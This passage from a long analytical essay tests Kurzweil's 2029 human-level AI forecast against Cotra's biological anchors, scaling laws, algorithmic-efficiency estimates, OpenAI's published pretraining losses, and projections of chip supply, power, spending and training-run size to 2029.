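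To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra compared their cost with what someone might pay. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so training with 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than the world's yearly output. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved the 50% date to 2040. In early 2026 she wrote that even her January forecasts for AI's software skills already looked much too conservative.

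Critics doubted that the anchors had anything to do with AI. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who sees that the moon travels through space and concludes that people will build spaceships once they can build ships as big as the moon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replies that no such shift has happened and that progress has come from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra's method assumed.

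### The lifetime figure and GPT-4

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check, because AI companies passed it years ago:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The calculation uses a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which is longer than people take to grow up. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the computing in one such lifetime. Yet METR puts GPT-4's 50% time horizon at three and a half minutes, and it could not have done a graduate's job.

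A lifetime's worth of computation was therefore not enough with the methods and data of the time. Human-level AI still may not need much more than 10²⁴ FLOP, since that amount is enough for a child and might be enough for an AI with a better training method. The comparison also favours the child, who is born with a brain shaped by evolution, while GPT-4's parameters started as random numbers.

The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is also uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which puts a lifetime's computation between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. At the top of that range, GPT-4's training used only a fifth of a lifetime's computation, so its failure to reach human level would not show that a full lifetime's computation is too little.

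### Scaling laws and effective compute

Companies spend so much on training because the results are partly predictable. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and researchers have found that it falls smoothly as computation grows, in patterns called scaling laws. If every tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by 10%, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP had a loss of 1.00, then training with 10²⁵ FLOP would give a loss of 0.90 and 10²⁶ would give 0.81. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before and reduces the loss by slightly less.

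Better algorithms and data lower the loss without extra computation. Effective compute is the amount of computation the old methods would have needed to get the same result, so it reflects both added computation and better methods. If a company trains with 3.6 times as much computation as last year, and its methods get three times as much out of each FLOP, its effective compute has grown by a factor of 3.6 × 3, or 10.8.

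Those are the actual growth rates for recent years, according to Epoch AI data quoted in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective. Combined growth in computation and algorithms was 10.7-fold a year before rounding, while Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold. Her spending and price forecasts were close, but she had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year instead of 200%. She based that figure mainly on one study of image recognition, where the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, and then assumed even slower progress. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like that.

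This error accounts for most of the difference between her date and today's forecasts. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median date of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

Companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, but two rough methods give similar answers for late 2026. One starts from Huang's statement that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Outside estimates of the largest runs are usually three to four months, according to the LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. If each chip does 4.5×10¹⁵ operations a second at best and achieves a third of that for 100 days, the total is

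100,000 × 4.5×10¹⁵ × ⅓ × 8.6×10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP

The other method extends the growth trend from GPT-4, which came out three and a half years before Astra. Growth of 3.6-fold a year over that time gives about 1.8×10²⁷ FLOP. Either estimate could be several times too high or too low, particularly the first, which depends on a chip seller's count and a guess about efficiency.

Astra's effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, is much larger. Algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, a combined gain of 3⁶, or 729, so training Astra with 2020 methods would have taken about 10³⁰ FLOP. That matches the lowest of Cotra's neural-network anchors, which she gave a one-in-five chance of being right.

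The threefold figure is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

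Their lower number doesn't refute Epoch AI's, because the models were tiny by current standards. Patel and Han point out that many design improvements helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment cannot detect. They also think careful selection of data may help large models less. If most of the gain does come from data, further gains could slow when companies run out of good text, unless AI-written text can replace it.

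A single number for algorithmic progress hides differences between training runs and between tasks. An improvement may have the same effect as ten times more compute in a large run but no effect in a small one, or it may help with programming but not with reading a floor plan. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, uses effective compute but lists this simplification among its limitations, along with leaving out the supply and quality of data.

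### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a rare direct measurement of this progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI methods only harness the intelligence a model gains from this stage.

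The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 20%, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.61, and the log-perplexity is 1.15. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

The table gives OpenAI's figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the probability that each corresponds to.

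| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Small changes in the loss can accompany enormous changes in ability. As Yudkowsky remarked in response to the chart, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so the expectation in the last row is an informed guess.

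METR then fitted two straight lines to the loss data for the released models (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

The sevenfold speedup overstates how much more productive OpenAI's research became, because the older pace was unusually slow. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, almost three years earlier. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the long-run average is the better guide. The loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years,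 or roughly 0.06 a year, which is well under half the recent pace.

Measurement problems could also have changed the shape of the curve. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small, and scores aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that such a problem caused the bend, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

Even so, the explanation makes only a limited difference to Kurzweil's date. Falling from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace, a little over one year at the long-run average and about five months at the new pace. Only the old pace would put Pachocki's next range beyond the end of 2029.

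The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he also published his company's loss curve. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o 127, largely because of reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

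Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, improve on the Epoch Capabilities Index when pretraining loss stays the same. At the same loss, scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. If closed models are similar, about half of recent progress would have continued without better pretraining.

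The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. An estimate of training needs based only on pretraining will therefore leave out much of what makes a model capable.

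### The claim that AI needs 10²⁶ parameters

One much higher estimate would rule out human-level AI by 2029, if it were right. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues concluded in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) that present methods would need 10²⁶ parameters to handle general language tasks autonomously. Just loading such a model would take 5×10¹⁵ of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth 40 million times Apple's market value. They calculated that it would take 70 years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, to make this possible.

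The Survival Game is a test that counts how many wrong answers an AI gives before it finds the right one. The AI has to keep trying, however hard the problem is. The test rates the AI by its average number of failures over many problems and by the variance, which measures how widely that number varies. An AI is at the "Limited" level if both are infinite and at the "Autonomous" level if both are finite, with a "Capable" level in between.

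The average number of failures before the AI solves a problem can be infinite even if most problems are easy. Suppose that for large k, the chance of exactly k failures shrinks in proportion to 1/kᵃ. The average is finite only if a is greater than 2, and the variance is finite only if a is greater than 3. If a is 1.9, the AI might solve most problems on the first attempt, but the rare ones that take millions of attempts push the average up without limit.

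Zhan and colleagues found that AI had reached the Autonomous level in recognising handwritten digits but was mostly at the Limited level in vision, search, recommendation and language. Scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, and the researchers extended this line to the Autonomous level.

The extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data. The largest models of the time had on the order of 10¹² parameters, and the extrapolation goes about fourteen factors of ten past that. It also assumes that only model size changes. Because the line is extended so far, an improvement in training or reasoning that moved or steepened it would change the answer enormously.

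Comparisons with biology also show that the result cannot be a requirement for human-level intelligence. The brain has at most about 10¹⁵ synapses, a hundred billion times fewer than the projected number of parameters. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which would take about 10⁵⁴ FLOP for 10²⁶ parameters. That is ten trillion times Cotra's figure for all of evolution, which produced human intelligence.

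Later models are strong evidence against the projection. Zhan and colleagues compared most AI systems of early 2025 to blind enumeration of possible answers, and their language tests included mathematics and programming. In 2026 AI solved every problem in FrontierMath's hardest level and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which no search through random proofs could have done. These models needed far fewer than 10²⁶ parameters.

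The test does show a real weakness in AI, which still fails unpredictably on some problems. The best models showed a mild version of this on *Humanity's First Exam*, where their scores fell from about 97% to 86% when they had to be right every time. But the Autonomous level is not a human standard. Most educated adults might not reach it either, because they would never solve some of the problems they met, however often they tried.

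### How the choice of anchor and algorithms changes the date

The most common mistake at this step is to treat one reference point as the amount of computing at which a machine becomes intelligent. Someone who did this with the lifetime anchor in 2020 would have expected human-level AI from GPT-4. With the evolution anchor, they would have dismissed the question for decades.

Ignoring algorithms is just as serious a mistake. The table starts from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and shows how long it would take to reach each anchor if growth stays constant.

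| Anchor, in FLOP with 2020 methods | Years from 2020, computation alone (3.6-fold a year) | Years from 2020, with better algorithms (10.7-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10²⁴ | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Short horizon, 10³⁰ | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| Medium horizon or genome, 10³³ | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| Long horizon, 10³⁶ | 23.4 | 12.6 |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 32.4 | 17.5 |

If only computation grew, AI would reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2038. If algorithms improved too, it would do so in early 2030, just after Kurzweil's deadline. If algorithms improved 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's small experiments, reaching the anchor would take 12 years from 2020 instead of 9.7.

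Estimating such dates from single values makes them look more exact than they are. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for treating the pace of algorithmic progress as a fixed number instead of a range. A careful estimate should give ranges for both the requirement and the growth rate, and allow for the chance that something other than computation limits AI. The growth rates in the table hold only if companies can keep making training runs more than three times as large every year.

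## Projecting the hardware available by the end of 2029

Training runs can keep growing more than threefold a year only if companies can buy, house and power enough chips. Kurzweil's forecast depends mainly on the price of computing, which has fallen more slowly than he expected in 2005. Total computing has grown much faster than its price has fallen, because companies now spend much more on it.

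### Kurzweil's price-performance curve

Kurzweil's best-known chart, in *The Singularity Is Near*, shows how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy at different dates. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, a page listing the chart's data sources, describes it as a logarithmic plot, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line.

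Kurzweil has since extended the chart. By his count, a dollar bought about 75 quadrillion times as many calculations per second in 2024 as in 1939. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 18 months.

Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Kurzweil told Edge that integrated circuits are the fifth technology to continue the same curve, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

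The law of accelerating returns goes further than a straight line on that chart. In the appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil derived "double exponential" growth, in which the doubling time itself gets shorter. He measured growth between two dates in a way equivalent to

yearly growth factor = (later value / earlier value)^(1/number of years)

Kurzweil's later figures show an 11,200-fold gain over the roughly 18 years after 2005, which is growth of 68% a year, or a doubling time of sixteen months. In a 2005 talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2005), he had said that everything in information technology was doubling every 12 to 15 months. Growth has therefore been exponential rather than double exponential, since the doubling time doesn't seem to have shortened in two decades.

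Other measurements give slower growth. *The Progress of Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus, found that computer power grew by close to 50% a year from 1940 to 2002. Epoch AI estimates that the computing speed an average dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 20 months.

Kurzweil's line is steeper partly because he plots record-setting machines. An investor's update of his chart, *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), notes that thousands of ordinary machines would lie below the line. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends the curve to 2023 and argues that estimates of a two- to three-year doubling time are poor guides to the future. Epoch AI's doubling time of 20 months is shorter than those estimates but longer than Kurzweil's 16 months. It is better for projecting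 what companies will own because they mostly buy ordinary chips.

### What $1,000 buys

In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by around 2020. The table compares his forecast with actual prices for AI chips. The 2025 value is Epoch AI's average for chips sold that quarter, converted to operations on 8-bit numbers. The last two rows extend that value at 49% a year.

| Year | Operations a second for $1,000 | Share of Kurzweil's 2005 brain estimate (10¹⁶) | Share of his 2024 brain estimate (10¹⁴) |
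|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (V100) | 10¹³ | 0.1% | 10% |
| End of 2025 | 1.75×10¹⁴ | 1.8% | 175% |
| End of 2026, on trend | 2.6×10¹⁴ | 2.6% | 260% |
| End of 2029, on trend | 8.6×10¹⁴ | 8.6% | 860% |

On the present trend, $1,000 will not buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second until about 2036, so the hardware prediction will come true about sixteen years late by Kurzweil's 2005 standard. It came true about five years late by his 2024 standard. The real position is slightly worse than the table shows, because the prices leave out servers, cooling and buildings, and the 2020 figure is for 16-bit numbers, which take about twice as much work as 8-bit ones.

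The prediction behind his 2045 date is less likely to come true. For $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, the computation it buys would have to double about 39 more times in twenty years, or once every six months. At one doubling every 20 months, that would take until the 2090s.

These misses matter less for the 2029 date, because a company would still build the first human-level AI if it needed a machine that costs millions. Kurzweil chose a budget of $1,000 because almost anyone could afford a brain's worth of computing at that price.

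### Whether the growth has to end

The standard objection is that exponential growth in a technology always ends. A new technology improves quickly at first, then slows as it nears a physical limit, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. Chipmakers are getting close to such a limit, since they now work at a scale approaching that of individual atoms.

Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology but argues that a new one takes over each time, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. In 2005 he expected three-dimensional molecular computing and nanotubes to replace today's transistors. The chart contains only four such replacements, few from which to infer a law. A successor would also have to be in mass production well before 2029 to affect his forecast, and neither of his candidates is in mass production now.

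Recent growth has come instead from moving computing from general-purpose processors to GPUs, and then to chips designed for neural networks. Engineers also found that AI works well with less precise numbers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which makes a chip about eight times as fast, but there is little or no room to do this again.

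Losing that source of growth is a reason to expect the trend to slow in the 2030s. It matters less for the next three years, because the chips that companies will install by then are mostly designed already.

### Three growth rates that people confuse

Speed per chip, speed per dollar and total capacity (the combined speed of all AI chips) all grow exponentially, but at very different rates. Epoch AI measures total capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's speed with 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, which does about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second.

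| What grows | Current rate | Growth over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a single chip | 1.6-fold a year since 2015 | 4-fold |
| Speed per dollar | 1.49-fold a year since 2023 | 3.3-fold |
| Capacity sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | 16-fold |
| Capacity sold to date | 2.6-fold in the latest year | 18-fold |

Total computing capacity grows faster than the performance of a single chip or the amount of computing a dollar buys. Projecting total capacity at the single-chip rate would therefore underestimate the hardware available in 2029 by more than a factor of four, while projecting chip performance or computing per dollar at the rate for total capacity would overestimate them.

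These growth rates are consistent with each other. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70% a year. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much speed, the capacity they add grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.49, or about 2.5, each year. More than half of that growth comes from larger budgets, which Kurzweil's curve does not include.

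Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that growth in sales had already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Capacity for running AI agents is growing faster than these totals suggest, because this work also depends on memory and on the links between chips, which newer systems have improved. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts that growth at 4.6-fold in a year.

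### The largest sites and the next chips

Which operating AI data centre is the largest depends on whether size is measured by power or by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site in Indiana first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Amazon built the site for Anthropic. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second, with 946 megawatts. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* still calls Colossus 2 the largest by computing capacity. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, which probably do less computing per watt.

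The record for computing capacity at one site doubled every seven months from August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow 35-fold in three years. Construction plans imply slower growth. Colossus 2 was due to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and Meta's Hyperion, the largest site then planned for the start of 2028, would have 3.7 million, which implies a doubling every ten months. Measured by power, the largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with about 2,263 megawatts by mid-2028.

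Nvidia has also published its chip plans. It began shipping its Rubin generation in 2026, plans a larger version, Rubin Ultra, for 2027, and has named a further generation, Feynman, for 2028. Nvidia sells these chips in racks, which are cabinets of tightly connected processors. A Rubin Ultra rack will hold 576 compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. It will draw about 600 kilowatts, compared with 120 to 130 kilowatts for a rack from the Blackwell generation.

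A chip's release date is a poor guide to when most units will be running. Nvidia's first 72-chip Blackwell racks came out in 2024, but companies didn't complete gigawatt-scale sites full of them until 2026. With the same delay, most Rubin Ultra racks would start running in 2029 and most Feynman racks after Kurzweil's deadline. A chip design still in a laboratory today has almost no chance of supplying much of the computing in 2029.

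### How many brains the chips of 2029 could match

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running, assuming chips take three months to install. Two assumptions about spending give a range for the end of 2029.

If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the number running will be

16 million × 2.5⁴ ≈ 625 million H100-equivalents

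In the slower case, spending stops growing after 2026, but each dollar keeps buying 49% more speed every year. Sales were about 13 million in 2025, so 2.5-fold growth gives 33 million in 2026 and a total of 53 million sold by the end of that year. The same money then buys 50 million in 2027, 74 million in 2028 and 110 million in 2029. That brings the total to 287 million, of which about 260 million would be running.

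Multiplying by 2×10¹⁵ gives 1.25×10²⁴ operations a second in the fast case and 5.2×10²³ in the slow one. The table shows these totals divided by four of the estimates for a single brain.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Brains matched, end of 2025 | End of 2029, flat spending | End of 2029, 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 10¹⁴ (Kurzweil, 2024) | 320 million | 5.2 billion | 12.5 billion |
| Middle: 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | 32 million | 520 million | 1.25 billion |
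| High: 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 320,000 | 5.2 million | 12.5 million |
| Extreme: 1.075×10²¹ (Dettmers) | 30 | 480 | 1,160 |

The brain estimate changes the answer by a factor of ten million, and the spending assumption by a factor of only 2.4. Even so, the projected hardware in every row has enough total computing speed for many brains. A shortage of total computing speed could keep human-level AI from being common in 2029, but it is very unlikely to keep it from existing.

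Real programs often reach only about a third of the chips' rated speed, memory may limit them further, and companies will use most of the chips for other things. Together, these limits might lower the figures ten- or even a hundredfold, which is still far less than the ten-million-fold gap between the lowest and highest brain estimates.

### Electric power

In the fast case, adding nearly 600 million H100-equivalents might take about 175 to 260 gigawatts of electricity, before cooling. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The estimate is based on Hyperion's planned 1,632 megawatts for 3.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 440 watts each. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year, so chips added by 2029 might average between 300 and 440 watts per H100-equivalent.

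About 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States. If that share holds, the country would need about 125 to 185 gigawatts for AI, compared with the average of 477 gigawatts it generated for all purposes in 2023. Nobody has plans on that scale for 2029. If spending stayed flat, AI would need about 70 to 100 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide. That is still several times what AI used at the end of 2025, but it is much more plausible.

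Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data center campuses of over 100 megawatts announced since 2021. Even at 100 megawatts each, they would total 35 gigawatts. North America accounts for 80% of the power in the 2025 proposals. The developers of the largest campuses plan to generate their own electricity off the grid, which avoids the wait for a connection but requires them to build a power station too. Many of the proposed sites will never open, since a proposal costs little.

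### Chips and memory

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, in factories that are mostly in Taiwan. It depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could therefore stop the growth in AI hardware within months, and projections based on past trends don't account for that risk.

In ordinary times, the tightest limit on production has been high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each chip. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. Epoch AI thinks it was perhaps the main constraint in late 2025. The shortage also raised prices for phones, cars and game consoles, whose makers buy memory from the same companies.

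These bottlenecks have not stopped growth so far. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest of the increase. Chip and memory makers can expand their factories by 2029 if they order equipment soon, but after earlier booms and busts they may be reluctant to build for demand that could disappear.

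### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it grew by 70% a year, it would reach $1.7 trillion in 2027, $2.9 trillion in 2028 and $4.9 trillion in 2029, or more than 4% of world output.

The largest buyers can no longer pay for such growth out of their earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Investors will lend a great deal to profitable companies, but they will want to see AI revenue that could eventually repay trillions of dollars.

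The hardware forecast is partly circular. Epoch AI argues that leading developers could sustain fourfold yearly growth in computing beyond the next few years only if AI greatly accelerated the economy, so the fast case for 2029 depends on AI being extremely useful by 2028. If it isn't, growth slows but doesn't stop. Even with flat spending, the stock of computing in the slow case grows about fivefold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029.

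### Local opposition

Local disputes can also hold up a site. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* described one in Pennsylvania, where Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from the nuclear plant beside its campus. Two utilities tried to cap the purchase at 300 megawatts, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs.

If one locality refuses a data center, the developer will probably move the project rather than reduce total capacity, because there are hundreds of other sites to choose from. Moving can still delay the project by a year or two, and a campus restarted in 2028 would be too late to be full of working chips by 2029. Statewide limits would reduce total capacity much more, especially in states with spare power.

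### What a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would take

Total capacity determines how many AIs could run at once, but training the most capable one requires many chips to work together on a single job. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and more than a hundred times the rough estimates for Astra.

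Rubin Ultra racks are the natural hardware for such a run in 2029. Each should do about 1.6×10¹⁸ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If training lasts four months, or 1.04×10⁷ seconds, and uses 40% of the rated speed, the requirement is

one rack: 1.6×10¹⁸ × 0.4 × 1.04×10⁷ ≈ 6.6×10²⁴ FLOP

racks needed: 2×10²⁹ / 6.6×10²⁴ ≈ 30,000

A rack might cost about $12 million, including its share of the data centre. The other rows change one assumption at a time, first switching to 8-bit numbers and then doubling the length of the run.

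| Training run | Racks | Cost | Power, before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 4 months | 30,000 | $360 billion | 18 gigawatts |
| 8-bit numbers, 4 months | 15,000 | $180 billion | 9 gigawatts |
| 8-bit numbers, 8 months | 7,500 | $90 billion | 4.5 gigawatts |

Epoch AI's 2024 study expected such a run to need 6 gigawatts, and its 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, put the cost of the cluster at about $200 billion. The power figure is between those in the last two rows, and the cost is slightly above the $180 billion for the 8-bit, four-month run. A company would keep using the equipment for years, so a single run would account for only part of the cost.

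No planned site is large enough for this training run. Even the least demanding version would need two campuses the size of Fairwater Wisconsin, and the 8-bit, four-month version would need four. Companies would have to split the run across several sites connected by very fast links. Epoch AI judged that supplying power would be a bigger obstacle than connecting the sites. It estimated that one company could secure between 2 and 45 gigawatts across the United States by 2030, enough for training runs of 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP.

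Delays between machines also limit the size of a training run. In each training step, data pass through the model's layers in order, corrections pass back, and the machines combine their results before the next step can begin. If a step takes at least one second, a 100-day run can have no more than 8.6 million steps, however many chips it uses. Engineers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the model very little. Epoch AI calculated that this "latency wall" would cap runs at 3×10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, at least fifteen times more than the run considered here, so it is very unlikely to matter by 2029. A shortage of data might matter, since the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for data allows only 6×10²⁸ FLOP.

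The run would also need a large share of the world's chips. Fifteen thousand racks equal about 24 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 260 million running in the flat-spending case. A typical frontier run has used about 2.5% of the installed total. OpenAI had about 10% to 15% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025, so with a similar share in 2029 it would have to use most of its chips for the run, leaving few to serve customers. The eight-month version would use about 5% of the world's capacity, but would have to start by the end of April 2029 to finish before the deadline.

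If the recent trend continues, companies will fall slightly short. The largest training run, growing 3.6-fold a year from an estimated 1.8×10²⁷ FLOP for Astra, would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029 and 2×10²⁹ in the spring of 2030. This shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty about algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2020 to 2029, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be equivalent to about 2×10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods, just above Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. If efficiency instead grows 1.9-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han measured in small models, the run would be equivalent to about 3×10³¹ FLOP, well below that anchor.

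### Which limit is likely to come first

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint and chip production the second. Power is still probably the first constraint on a single giant training run, because the run needs several gigawatts at once from a few well-connected sites.

Money now looks more likely than power to end the 2.5-fold growth in the world's total capacity. Companies can solve much of the power problem by paying for it. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the GPUs would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs themselves, and that developers could add a lot of gas or solar generation within three to five years. There is no similar way around the need for nearly $5 trillion a year. If AI revenue keeps multiplying, however, power could become the main obstacle again.

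GPU rental prices would help show whether money, power or memory is the limit. They rose by about 30% in early 2026, a sign that buyers wanted more chips than they could get and that money was not yet the limit. If money runs short, the large cloud companies will cut their spending plans, chips will become easier to buy and rents will fall. If power runs short, rents will stay high while finished chips sit in warehouses, and the delay between selling a chip and running it will grow well beyond three months. A memory shortage would also keep rents high, but powered buildings would stand empty for lack of chips. The cloud companies' spending plans for 2028 should be the earliest useful evidence, because equipment ordered much later than that will not be running by the end of 2029.

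## Checking whether current chips are too slow

By 2029 companies will very probably own chips that can match the arithmetic of many brains. People who call present chips too slow often mean something else, and the phrase covers at least four claims:

- Too little arithmetic: the chips cannot do enough operations a second.
- Too little data movement: memory delivers numbers so slowly that the arithmetic units sit idle.
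- Too slow in sequence: thinking takes many steps that must follow one another, so adding chips does not shorten it.
- Too costly: the chips can do the work, but a person does it for less.

### Arithmetic and the physical ceiling for GPUs

By most estimates, current chips do arithmetic fast enough to match the brain. One B200 does 4.5×10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is probably enough. Matching the brain would take hundreds of thousands of chips only on extreme estimates, such as the one Dettmers made in 2015.

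A more careful version of the claim is that GPUs are about to stop improving. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when that might happen. Its model uses data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and attributes almost all their progress to smaller transistors and more processing cores. Transistors cannot shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of an atom. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, but this also has a limit. The model's median dates for reaching the two limits are 2030 and 2033, and it predicts that GPUs will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

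That ceiling applies to 32-bit numbers and leaves out tensor cores, the units that do most AI arithmetic, which is why it looks lower than the speed of a B200. An H100 is about 30 times as fast with tensor cores and 8-bit numbers as it is by Epoch AI's measure. If that ratio held, the ceiling for AI work would be 3×10¹⁵ to 3×10¹⁶ operations a second, so the best possible GPU might be anywhere from no faster than a B200 to about seven times as fast. The model also leaves out chips stacked in three dimensions, which could raise the limit. Even if each chip reached its limit, companies could get more computing power by buying more chips.

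### The von Neumann bottleneck

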